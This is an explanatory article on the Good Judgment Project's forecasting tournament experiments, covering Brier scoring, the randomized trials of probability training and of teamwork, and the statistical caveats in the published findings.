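# The Good Judgment Project's experiments on training and teaming forecasters

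## The tournament, the design of the experiments and the scoring

The Good Judgment Project was a research group led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Between 2011 and 2015, it recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events around the world. It was one of five competitors in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and it won. The tournament was part of a program called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which IARPA funded from 2010 to 2015 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). The project also ran experiments within its own entry, randomly assigning volunteers to take or not take a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and to work alone or in online teams. *Psychological Strategies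 for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the first two years.

### Why IARPA held a tournament

Policymakers routinely ask intelligence agencies what will happen abroad, and what would follow if the United States took a particular action. In *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, Matheny (2010) wrote that the agencies usually answered in words rather than numbers, relied on the judgment of single analysts or small groups, and generally did not measure how much the analysts disagreed. Such forecasts are hard to check afterwards. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context.

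IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), pointed out that many events of interest to national security leave too little data for a statistical model, so forecasting them requires judgment. Earlier research had found that individual experts and deliberating groups were consistently less accurate than a mathematical pooling of many independent judgments. Two simple ways of pooling had proved hard to beat, a plain average and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. IARPA wanted methods that would beat both. It asked competitors to improve on the plain average of forecasts from a separate group, which the government would recruit, by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. The evidence IARPA cited gave little reason to expect that letting forecasters talk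 to each other would help, which made teams worth testing.

The National Research Council called for something similar in *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), which urged the agencies to attach numeric probabilities to well-defined events, to measure how well analysts' confidence matched outcomes, and to hold an "Analytical Olympics" for analysts and methods. IARPA had already issued its call for the tournament in June 2010, although *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the tournament as a response to a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report.

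IARPA's program page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, lists five prime contractors: two universities (George Mason and the University of California, Berkeley), Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory and Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group. Mellers and her co-authors are therefore slightly imprecise when they call all five competitors university-based research groups. The Good Judgment Project held its contract through the universities of California and Pennsylvania. All five groups received the same questions, about 100 a year, but each recruited its own forecasters and chose how to question them and combine their answers. The groups sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study.

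IARPA scored each group's combined forecast, so the Good Judgment Project's win reflects the combined effect of its methods. Tetlock and colleagues credit the win to the recruitment of better forecasters, the training, the teams and markets, and the statistical methods that combined the forecasts. The win alone cannot show which of these mattered. To find out, the project had to compare its own volunteers after randomly assigning them to different conditions. IARPA (2017) later released the project's forecasts from all four years to the public, so outsiders can check those comparisons too.

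### Participants, questions and pay

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Year 1 began with 2,246 people. The entrants were 83% men and 76% US citizens. Their average age was 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

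IARPA had asked for study populations broadly like the analysts who work across the US intelligence agencies, whose education ranges from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. The volunteers had similar levels of education, but they were not a cross-section of the public. Mellers and colleagues report in their 2015 paper that the 743 volunteers who forecast in both years and made at least 30 predictions averaged 8.56 out of 12 on a short test of pattern recognition, against 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. Random assignment makes trained and untrained volunteers comparable with each other, but it does not show whether a course that helps these volunteers would help other people.

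IARPA chose the questions. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or a confidence vote, or otherwise leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters answered with a number from 0% (certain it will not happen) to 100% (certain it will) and could change it on the website as often as they liked until the question closed. Most questions, like this one, had two possible outcomes. Some had three to five, such as one on who would win Taiwan's January 2012 presidential election, and some were conditional, asking whether one event would happen if another did. The wording had to specify in advance what would count. One question defined a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Over the two years, 199 questions closed, 85 in the first and 114 in the second, after staying open for an average of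 102 days.

The project paid forecasters for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. Those who answered at least 25 questions in a season received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, and those who came back received another $100. IARPA's rules excluded any approach that relied on money as a reward for performance, so the project offered status instead. Leader boards showed the scores of the top 10% in each experimental condition, and teams could see how they ranked. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on the project, said that forecasters were competing for reputation.

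Beyond the minimum of 25, people answered whichever questions they wished. This presumably kept volunteers interested, but it complicates the scoring because someone could look good by picking easy questions.

### The designs of the first two years

In Year 1 the project varied two things at once, the first of which was training. One group received none, a second took a course in imagining alternative scenarios, and a third took a course in probability. Both courses took about 45 minutes at the start of the season, and forecasters could go back to the material later.

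The second was what Mellers and colleagues call group influence, which had four levels:

- Independent forecasters worked alone and saw nothing of what others predicted.
- Crowd-belief forecasters also worked alone, but the website showed them the distribution of other people's forecasts.
- Team forecasters worked in online groups of up to 25, where they could share information and criticize each other's reasoning. They also received instruction in how to work as a team, so this arm tests teamwork and instruction together.
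- Prediction-market forecasters traded contracts on the events.

The project randomly assigned each volunteer to one of twelve conditions, one for each combination of three levels of training and four of group influence. This factorial design lets researchers estimate the effect of training across all levels of group influence, and vice versa. They can also test whether the two interact, for instance whether training helps people working alone more than people in teams.

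For Year 2 the project kept what had worked best and shrank the grid to two by three.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Season | September 2011 to April 2012 | June 2012 to April 2013 |
| Training | none, scenario, probability | none, probability |
| Group influence | independent, crowd-belief, team, prediction market | independent, team, prediction market |
| Outside the grid | nothing | five elite teams of 12 |
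| People giving probabilities | 1,593 | 943 |
| Market traders | 653 | 705 |
| Largest team size | 25 | 15 |

The 2014 results leave out the prediction-market arms in both years. Traders buy and sell without stating probabilities, so they have no individual forecasts to score the way the project scored everyone else's. The results cover nine conditions in Year 1, with an average of 177 people in each, and four in Year 2, with slightly more than 200 in each. The project filled the elite teams with the 60 top performers of Year 1, five from each condition. Because it picked these people for their scores, a comparison between them and the other forecasters is not randomized.

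Most Year 2 participants (86%) had taken part in Year 1. Those whose condition still existed stayed in it. The crowd-belief condition had been dropped, so the project randomly assigned its forecasters to work independently or in a team, unless they had qualified for the elite teams. It randomly assigned people who had taken the scenario course to the probability course or to no training. It randomly assigned new recruits across the grid.

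The rule for the scenario trainees put people into the Year 2 "no training" group who had received some training a year earlier. If that training still helped them, the group forecast better than a wholly untrained group would have. On this count, the measured gap between the trained and untrained groups is more likely to understate the effect of the probability course than to overstate it.

Few people dropped out during a season (7% in Year 1 and 3% in Year 2), but many did not return for the next one. The conditions in which people gave probabilities shrank from 1,593 participants in Year 1 to 943 in Year 2, even counting new recruits. Departures were not random, so if discouraged forecasters quit one condition more readily than another, the Year 2 groups were somewhat less comparable than random assignment had made them. The second year is also not an independent replication of the first,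 because most Year 2 participants were returnees, some of them in the same condition as before.

### The Brier score

The project told all its forecasters to aim for the lowest possible Brier score, a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum over the outcomes:

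Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the forecast for outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 or 0. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2.

Mellers and colleagues work through a forecast of 90%. Someone who gives a 90% chance that Berlusconi will leave office also gives a 10% chance that he will stay. If he leaves, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If he stays, it is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Forecasting 90% instead of 50% therefore improves the score by 0.48 if he leaves, but worsens it by 1.12 if he stays.

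The rule also has the property that statisticians call "proper": forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. For a question with two outcomes the algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f, the score he or she should expect is

2p(1 − f)² + 2(1 − p)f² = 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.42, while rounding up to 100% to look decisive raises it to 0.60.

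Because people could revise their forecasts, the project averaged each person's daily scores on each question, then averaged across questions. People therefore scored better if they were right early than if they were right only on the last day.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw averages would be misleading when forecasters choose their own questions, so the project standardized the scores within each question. This usually means subtracting the average score on a question from the forecaster's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of all scores on that question.

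Suppose Anna scores 0.15 on an easy question, where the average score is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.10, and Ben scores 0.60 on a hard one, where the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.40. Lower scores are better, so Anna's raw score is far better than Ben's. But her standardized score is +0.5, half a standard deviation worse than the average on her question, while Ben's is −0.5, half a standard deviation better than the average on his.

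A standardized score only compares forecasters with one another, so by itself it does not show whether any of them was good enough to be useful. A forecaster's score also depends on who else answers the question, because the average is harder to beat when a question attracts mainly strong forecasters.

On the running scoreboard, a forecaster who skipped a question received the average score of the others in the same condition, which gave people a reason to answer when they thought they knew more than their peers. In their 2015 analysis, Mellers and colleagues dropped these filled-in scores and used only actual forecasts.

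### Calibration and resolution

A poor Brier score can come from different faults, and a standard piece of algebra separates them:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

To calculate the three terms, sort N forecasts into groups, so that every forecast in group k gives the same probability fₖ. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in the group, ōₖ the share of its events that happened, and ō the share that happened overall. Then

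Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

This form of the formula counts only the squared error for the event itself and gives a score from 0 to 1. For questions with two outcomes, doubling that score puts it back on the scale from 0 to 2.

The calibration term measures the distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that mostly happen from those that mostly do not. The formula subtracts this term because higher resolution is better. Variability depends only on how often the events occur, so a forecaster's skill cannot change it. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

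A forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance and another ten a 20% chance. Seven of the first ten happen, and one of the second ten does. Eight of the 20 events happen, so ō is 0.4.

- Calibration: both groups are off by 0.1, and 0.1² = 0.01.
- Resolution: the groups' frequencies, 0.7 and 0.1, each lie 0.3 from the overall 0.4, and 0.3² = 0.09.
- Variability: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, or 0.32 on the project's scale. A second forecaster, who knows only that about 40% of such events happen, says 40% every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so both terms are zero and the score is 0.24, or 0.48 on the project's scale. The first forecaster's probabilities are all ten points too high, but they are still much more useful.

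## The trials of training: what was taught and what it changed

### The two courses of Year 1

The scenario course taught forecasters to imagine how events might unfold before settling on a probability. They practiced thinking up new futures and drawing decision trees. They also learned not to overpredict change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The course's acronym was QUEST: question views, use plausible best-case and worst-case scenarios, explore assumptions, consider several of them, and take heed of biases. The project designed the course to closely resemble training the intelligence agencies already used, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016).

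The probability course concentrated on numbers and used the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reprints the Year 2 version. That version follows CHAMP from start to finish, although Chang and colleagues describe it as a merger of the two Year 1 courses.

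The course's first guideline, on comparison classes, uses the example of whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia on 1 March 2013. The course puts the chance that an autocracy more than 50 years old survives another year at about 90%. The family had ruled for 80 years, so the starting estimate is about 90%, rather than the 50% that someone who knows nothing about the country may be tempted to give.

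Next, the forecaster learns that King Abdullah is ill. Suppose he has a 25% chance of dying before the deadline, and the regime has a 20% chance of collapsing if he dies and a 10% chance if he lives. The overall chance of collapse is

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125

so the monarchy has an 87.5% chance of surviving, only slightly below the starting estimate. If assassins killed the next two men in line, the forecaster would need a different comparison class, and the course suggests about even odds of collapse.

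The base rate depends on which reference class the forecaster picks. Chang and colleagues apply base rates to the US belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them, about 13% had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries did. The highest rate is about four times the lowest, but all are far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence.

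The other CHAMP guidelines were also rules of thumb. In one example, one school of thought implies a 30% to 60% chance that Iran would test a nuclear weapon by the end of 2012, and another implies 1% to 20%. The course averages the midpoints to get about 27%. On historical trends, the course advises forecasters to lower a probability as a deadline approaches and nothing happens.

That last rule had already failed in Year 1, on a question about a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea. Many of the best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and cut their estimates as the weeks passed. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The Year 2 course kept the rule but added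 a warning about events that a single impulsive person can cause.

Forecasters also practiced by answering 30 true-or-false questions of general knowledge and saying how confident they were in each answer. They then received scores for calibration and resolution. At the end of the course, the project promised to send periodic reminders and tips because it knew that such lessons often fade. If it kept that promise, the experiment tested the effect of a course of under an hour plus reminders, rather than the course alone.

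### CHAMPS KNOW

In the third year the project revised the guidelines, drawing partly on what its best forecasters did, and added four on politics. It also changed what the letters H, A and P stood for.

| Guideline | Advice to the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Start from how often similar events have happened |
| Hunt for the right information | Look for evidence that bears on the question |
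| Adjust and update | Change the forecast when new evidence warrants it |
| Mathematical and statistical models | Use a model's predictions where they exist |
| Post-mortem analysis | Go back over past forecasts to learn from them |
| Select the right questions | Choose subjects where you have an advantage |
| Know the power players | Work out what the main political actors want |
| Norms and protocols | Consider how institutions constrain the outcome |
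| Other perspectives | Seek out political views besides your own |
| Wildcards | Allow for accidents and other surprises |

In Year 4 the sixth guideline became advice on how much effort to devote to each question.

### How much accuracy improved

Mellers and colleagues found that in Year 1 both courses beat no training, and the probability course beat the scenario course. If the two courses worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 3% of the time (p = .026). The evidence that the scenario course beat no training was stronger (p < .001), as was the evidence for the probability course in Year 2.

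Training improved both calibration and resolution, but the evidence was much stronger for resolution (p < .001 in both years, compared with just under .05 for calibration). Overconfident forecasters can improve their calibration just by moving all their probabilities toward 50%, but this doesn't change their resolution, because the same events remain grouped together. Since resolution improved too, the trained forecasters must also have become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

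For questions open at least a month, Mellers and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasts made at different times. In Year 1, untrained people working alone had average scores of 0.44 in the first week, 0.40 in the middle two weeks and 0.31 in the last week (lower is more accurate). Those with probability training averaged 0.40, 0.36 and 0.29. Trained people were therefore about as accurate in the first week as untrained people were in the middle two weeks. In Year 2, the benefit of training was statistically reliable only in the middle period.

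Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to all four years. Their sample appears to consist of people who worked alone.

| | People, untrained / trained | Mean Brier score, untrained / trained | Standardized score, untrained / trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability | 152 / 119 | 0.42 / 0.38 | +0.07 / −0.05 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario | 152 / 113 | 0.42 / 0.38 | +0.07 / −0.06 | 11% |
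| Year 2 | 194 / 205 | 0.39 / 0.34 | +0.05 / −0.10 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 116 / 97 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.00 / −0.09 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 131 / 102 | 0.38 / 0.35 | −0.01 / −0.08 | 7% |

The 10% improvement in Year 1 is about the same as the gap between someone who always put 54% on whatever then happened and someone who always put 56% on it. On a question with two outcomes, the first would score 0.42 and the second 0.39. But always saying 50% scores 0.50, so the untrained group was only 0.08 better than that and the trained group 0.12 better.

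Individuals' standardized scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 within each group, so the effect of probability training was about half a standard deviation in the first two years and about 0.3 standard deviations in the last two. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 63% of the time in Year 1, 66% in Year 2, and 58% in Years 3 and 4.

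The trials do not show whether the added guidelines helped or hurt, because the project never randomly assigned some forecasters to the shorter list, CHAMP, and others to the longer one, CHAMPS KNOW. The gains from training were smaller after the project lengthened the list, but the forecasters and questions had changed too, and in Year 3 people from rival groups in the tournament joined the pool.

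### Where the published results disagree

Chang and colleagues' paper contains two errors. The abstract gives the range of improvement as 6 to 11%, but the table shows 12% for Year 2. The text also swaps the two groups in Year 4, which would make the trained forecasters the less accurate group. The table agrees with the paper's conclusions, so its figures are the ones to use.

The disagreement over the scenario course is more important. Chang and colleagues found no difference between the two Year 1 courses, whereas Mellers and colleagues found the probability course better. The samples may explain part of this. Mellers and colleagues also counted people who worked in teams or saw the crowd's forecasts, and only among these people did the probability course have a clear lead late in a question. In the last week, team members averaged 0.19 after the probability course and 0.24 after the scenario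 course. People working alone averaged 0.29 after either course.

The scenario course is also the closest thing to a placebo in these trials. The untrained volunteers took no course, so a gap between them and the trained group could partly reflect the extra attention or a greater sense of commitment. Comparing two courses of equal length removes that explanation, but the two papers report conflicting results for that comparison. Because the scenario course resembled what analysts already learned, an agency deciding whether to switch would want to know the advantage of one course over the other rather than over no training.

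### The people left out of the count

Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, reasoning that the rest had probably not taken the task seriously. But the project assigned people to training before they answered any questions, and training may have affected how many they answered. If so, the filter can remove different kinds of people from the trained and untrained groups, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

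Suppose each group has 60 keen forecasters who average 0.36 and 40 casual ones who average 0.46, so that both groups average 0.40. The course has no effect on anyone's accuracy, but it makes 20 casual people answer too few questions to meet the threshold. The remaining trained forecasters average 0.385, so the course seems to have improved accuracy by about 4%. The filter could also hide part of a real benefit, if the course led some of the best forecasters to answer only the questions they knew most about.

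Trained people attempted fewer questions in Year 1. Moore and colleagues report that, among those working alone, the untrained attempted an average of 52 questions, compared with 46 for people who took the probability course and 45 for those who took the scenario course. Their counts of people in each condition allow a rough estimate of how many the filter removed. If Chang and colleagues drew their sample from these same groups, they kept about 64% of the untrained people in Year 1, but 54% of those with probability training and 52% of those with scenario training. On the same assumption, they kept about 40% of the untrained and 33% of the trained in Year 3.

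In Year 2, however, when the gain was largest, the shares were almost equal, at 73% and 72%. Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit in results covering nearly everyone who gave probabilities in the first two years. The filter may have changed the size of the effect, but it is unlikely to have created it. The results for Years 3 and 4 are less secure, because the gains were smaller, with p-values of .021 and .028, and a smaller bias could explain them.

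### Which guidelines mattered

In Year 4, whenever trained forecasters explained a forecast, the project asked them to tick the guidelines they had used. The forecasters wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one guideline in 69% of them. Chang and colleagues then compared the scores of the accompanying forecasts.

Forecasts with comparison classes ticked had the best (lowest) average score, 0.17, followed by models and question selection at 0.26 each. Those with "other perspectives" ticked averaged 0.63, and those with post-mortems averaged 1.04, although only 88 explanations mentioned post-mortems. When Chang and colleagues analyzed all ten guidelines together, comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores, post-mortems and "other perspectives" with significantly worse ones, and the other seven showed no significant association. They label these averages as standardized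 scores, which should center near zero, but all of them are well above it, so the values are useful mainly for ranking the guidelines.

The ranking does not show how much each guideline contributed to accuracy, because forecasters chose when to use it. A question about whether a long-serving president will stay in office has an obvious comparison class and is also fairly easy, so good scores could come from the question rather than the method. More skilled forecasters may also have chosen that guideline more often. Post-mortems were probably a result of poor forecasts rather than a cause of them, since Chang and colleagues point out that people usually conduct them after a forecast has gone wrong.

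The statistics probably also overstate the certainty. The analysis treats each explanation as independent, even though one person could write many and forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Forecasts with at least one guideline ticked also scored slightly worse (0.42) than trained forecasters' forecasts with none (0.37), which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that using the guidelines produces the gain.

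Chang and colleagues also compared the probability guidelines with the political ones and found that only the probability guidelines were associated with better scores. Before the comparison, they removed post-mortems from the first set and "other perspectives" from the second, having already seen that both were associated with poor scores. They concede that they cannot rule out a role for the other guidelines. To test for one, researchers would have to randomly assign people to courses with different parts left out, which the project did not do.

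### Whether training worked by making people update more

Training might help simply because it gets people to revise their forecasts more often. Chang and colleagues call the average number of forecasts a person makes per question "targeted practice". The trained group had a higher average every year: 1.58 against 1.35 in Year 1, 1.56 against 1.47 in Year 2, 4.27 against 1.90 in Year 3, and 3.11 against 2.53 in Year 4.

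Chang and colleagues tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much training raises the number of updates and how much accuracy improves with more updates among people with the same training. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of training's benefit that comes from updating more. This effect was significant in Year 1 and borderline in Year 3 (p = .05), but not significant in Year 2 or Year 4. The results therefore support the account in only two of the four years, although the paper's discussion says three.

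Even in those two years, the indirect effect was small: −0.02 on the standardized scale, or about a fifth of the total benefit of training (0.12 in Year 1 and 0.09 in Year 3). The Year 3 figure may also depend on a few very active people. The trained group's average was more than double the other group's, yet the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06), which suggests that individuals varied greatly.

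Mellers and colleagues instead checked whether the effect of training disappeared once they accounted for how often people updated and when they made their first forecast. The effect remained in both years. Neither analysis is conclusive, because nobody randomly assigned people to update more, and keen forecasters may be both more active and more accurate for other reasons. But together they suggest that most of the benefit of training came from something other than increased activity.

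Extra effort does not seem to explain why training improved accuracy either. In Year 4, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, while untrained forecasters reported 4.1 hours, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The course was not useful only to the ablest volunteers. Chang and colleagues combined tests of pattern recognition, numeracy and the ability to resist an intuitive wrong answer into one measure of cognitive ability. People with higher scores forecast better in every year, but they did not gain more from training. In Year 1 they gained somewhat less from the scenario course, a difference that did not appear in later years.

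### Overconfidence

Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence, one fault the course was meant to correct. They used 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over the first three years, leaving out the scenario-trained group. They defined overconfidence as the average probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely, minus the share of forecasts in which that outcome occurred.

Among people working alone, the untrained were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time, which made them overconfident by about 4.3 points (the percentages are rounded). Trained people were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time, a gap of 2.0 points. Training halved overconfidence, with nearly two thirds of the change coming from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. There was little overconfidence to reduce, since even the untrained were well below the 9-point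 average in a review of earlier studies cited by Moore and colleagues.

Moore and colleagues add in a note that the scenario course had no effect on calibration or overconfidence. If it improved accuracy, as both other papers found, it presumably did so through better resolution.

The benefit of probability training did not fade measurably during the season. Moore and colleagues suggest that regular feedback may have helped it last, since all forecasters could see their Brier scores. They cannot say which part of the course reduced overconfidence. Even trained forecasters remained overconfident in their most extreme forecasts, and in every condition accuracy fell as confidence approached 100%. Across the whole sample, forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made with 95% confidence.

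## The trials of teams: working together against working alone

### Why discussion might help or hurt

When people forecast alone, some guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels part of the error. It cancels less when the errors are more closely correlated. Suppose each forecaster typically misses by 20 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of 15 forecasts typically misses by about 5 points (20 divided by the square root of 15). If the forecasters talk to one another and their errors become correlated at 0.3, the average typically misses by about 12 points, and adding more forecasters can't bring that below about 11.

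Groups have other weaknesses. Mellers and colleagues mention free-riding and a tendency to overlook information that only one member has. Groupthink, a term associated with the psychologist Irving Janis, is the tendency of close-knit groups to put agreement ahead of a realistic look at the alternatives. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of experiments in which groups were usually more prone to biased judgment than individuals.

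But people who talk can also correct one another. One tournament question asked whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Someone who had read that most members were in favor might expect a quick vote. A teammate who knew the many ways the Security Council's permanent members can delay a vote could point out the mistake.

### What the teams did

Team members shared news articles, reasoning and criticism on a website, but each entered their own forecast, so the team never had to agree on a number.

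Crowd-belief forecasters saw other people's forecasts but not the reasons behind them. Team members could hold discussions, but the website did not systematically show them their teammates' forecasts, so the two conditions differed in more than discussion.

Team members were also told to insist on good evidence and taught how to explain a forecast, criticize one constructively and build an effective team. The trials cannot separate the effect of this extra instruction from that of working together.

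Other features of the design may have protected the teams from groupthink. According to Horowitz and colleagues, who studied Years 2 and 3, teams had no appointed leaders, most members used pseudonyms, and everyone could see how accurate each teammate had been. Members could therefore gain standing through accuracy rather than seniority. The results may not carry over to a committee that meets in person under a senior official.

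### How much better team members forecast

In Year 1, team members were more accurate than crowd-belief forecasters, who were more accurate than independent forecasters (p < .001 for both comparisons). In Year 2, team members again beat independent forecasters.

Working in teams improved accuracy more than training did. In their 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues report that teamwork had a correlation of −.30 with the standardized Brier score, compared with −.17 for probability training (lower scores are more accurate). If about half of the sample worked in teams and about half had training, these correlations correspond to score differences of roughly 0.6 and 0.35 standard deviations.

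The next table shows average Brier scores at three points during questions that stayed open for at least a month. The first number in each cell is for untrained people and the second is for people with probability training.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, independent | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| Year 1, crowd-belief | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
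| Year 1, team | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Year 2, independent | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.24 |
| Year 2, team | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.16 |

Among untrained people in Year 1, the advantage of team members over independent forecasters grew from 0.02 in the first week to 0.09 in the last, as one would expect if teammates gradually find and share information. In Year 2, however, untrained team members were already 0.08 ahead in the first week.

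Untrained forecasters who saw other people's forecasts beat untrained forecasters who worked alone by only 0.01 or 0.02. The benefit was larger for trained forecasters, reaching 0.06 in the last week. These appear to be raw scores, so some of the differences may reflect which questions people chose to answer.

As with training, most of the evidence that teaming helped concerns resolution, which was higher in teams in both years (p < .001). Teams were also better calibrated in Year 2 (p = .008).

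Later results for ordinary teams look weaker. Horowitz and colleagues combined Years 2 and 3 and found that ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals. Their conclusion that teams "far outperformed individuals" fits the elite teams, which did much better than both ordinary teams and individuals.

### When the teams were wrong

Trained teams did worse than untrained independents on the Year 1 question about a deadly clash at sea, with Brier scores of 1.44 and 1.31 respectively. The outcome depended on the stabbing of a South Korean coast guard officer. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored about 1.44, and one of 19% about 1.31. The gap was therefore equivalent to only about four percentage points, but the Brier score penalizes errors heavily when forecasters give a low probability to an event that happens.

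Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so one surprise does not show that the teams reasoned badly. The stabbing also shows a limit to pooling information, because nobody was planning it and the teams could not have learned of it through discussion.

### Whether effort explains the gain

Team members attempted fewer questions than people working alone but updated their forecasts slightly more often. They averaged 1.5 forecasts per question in Year 1 and 1.6 in Year 2, compared with 1.3 and 1.4 for people working alone. The benefit of teams remained in both years after Mellers and colleagues accounted for the number of updates and the date of the first forecast.

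The 2015 paper adds a second measure of effort, the time people spent viewing a question before they forecast. In a statistical model, team members spent longer on questions and updated more often, and people who did either tended to be more accurate. Multiplying the model's coefficients along each path suggests that the two habits together account for about a third of the teams' advantage, though this estimate is rough, like the similar one for training. Mellers and colleagues suggest that people in teams may have worked harder for the sake of the group, in which case teams helped by motivating their members as well as by sharing information.

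Team members who posted more comments were more accurate, with correlations of −.19 in Year 1 and −.22 in Year 2. Commenting may have helped them, but keen and well-informed people probably comment more.

### Whether training still helps people in teams

In Year 2, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else. The effect of training therefore depended on whether people worked in a team (p = .018). One explanation is that teammates supply some of what the course teaches, for instance by asking how often similar events have happened.

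The scores over time only partly fit this explanation. Trained and untrained teams both averaged 0.16 in the last week of a question, and trained teams did slightly worse in the first week. But in the middle two weeks, training improved scores by 0.04 for teams and 0.03 for independents. In Year 1, teams with probability training beat untrained teams in all three periods, and Mellers and colleagues report no interaction for that year.

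### Counting people or counting teams

The statistical tests appear to treat each forecaster as an independent observation. But teammates read the same articles and arguments, so their scores are likely to be correlated. Fifteen people on one team therefore provide less evidence about teamwork than 15 people on 15 different teams.

The approximately 530 people assigned to teams in Year 1 formed at least 21 teams, given the limit of 25 members, or about 35 if teams averaged 15 members, as the 2015 paper indicates. In Year 2, slightly more than 400 people formed at least 27 teams of up to 15 members.

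A rough correction multiplies the variance of a team condition's average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' scores. With teams of 15 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.4. If the team and independent conditions are equally large and their scores equally spread, the consequences for Year 2 are as follows:

- The overall benefit of teams is safe. The test statistic falls from 7.9 to about 6.1, and would still be about 2.8 if all the members of each team had identical scores.
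- The interaction with training is not. Its p-value rises from .018 to about .07, above the usual threshold of .05.

The finding that teams make training less necessary therefore rests on one year's data and a test that probably overstates the evidence.

### Whether the combined forecast improves

The evidence so far is about individual forecasters, but IARPA scored each group's combined forecast. Team members can be better forecasters on average than people working alone and still produce a worse combined forecast.

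Suppose an event happens after five independent forecasters gave it chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their individual Brier scores average 0.22, but their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.18. Five members of a team discuss the same question and all say 68%. Each scores about 0.205, better than the independent forecasters' average score of 0.22. But averaging improves a set of forecasts only to the extent that they differ, so the team's combined forecast also scores about 0.205, worse than the 0.18 for the independent forecasters' combined forecast.

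*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared the combined forecasts of a prediction market with those of "prediction polls", in which people stated probabilities alone or in teams. More than 2,400 people were randomly assigned to these methods and forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. Team polls beat the market once the researchers combined the forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

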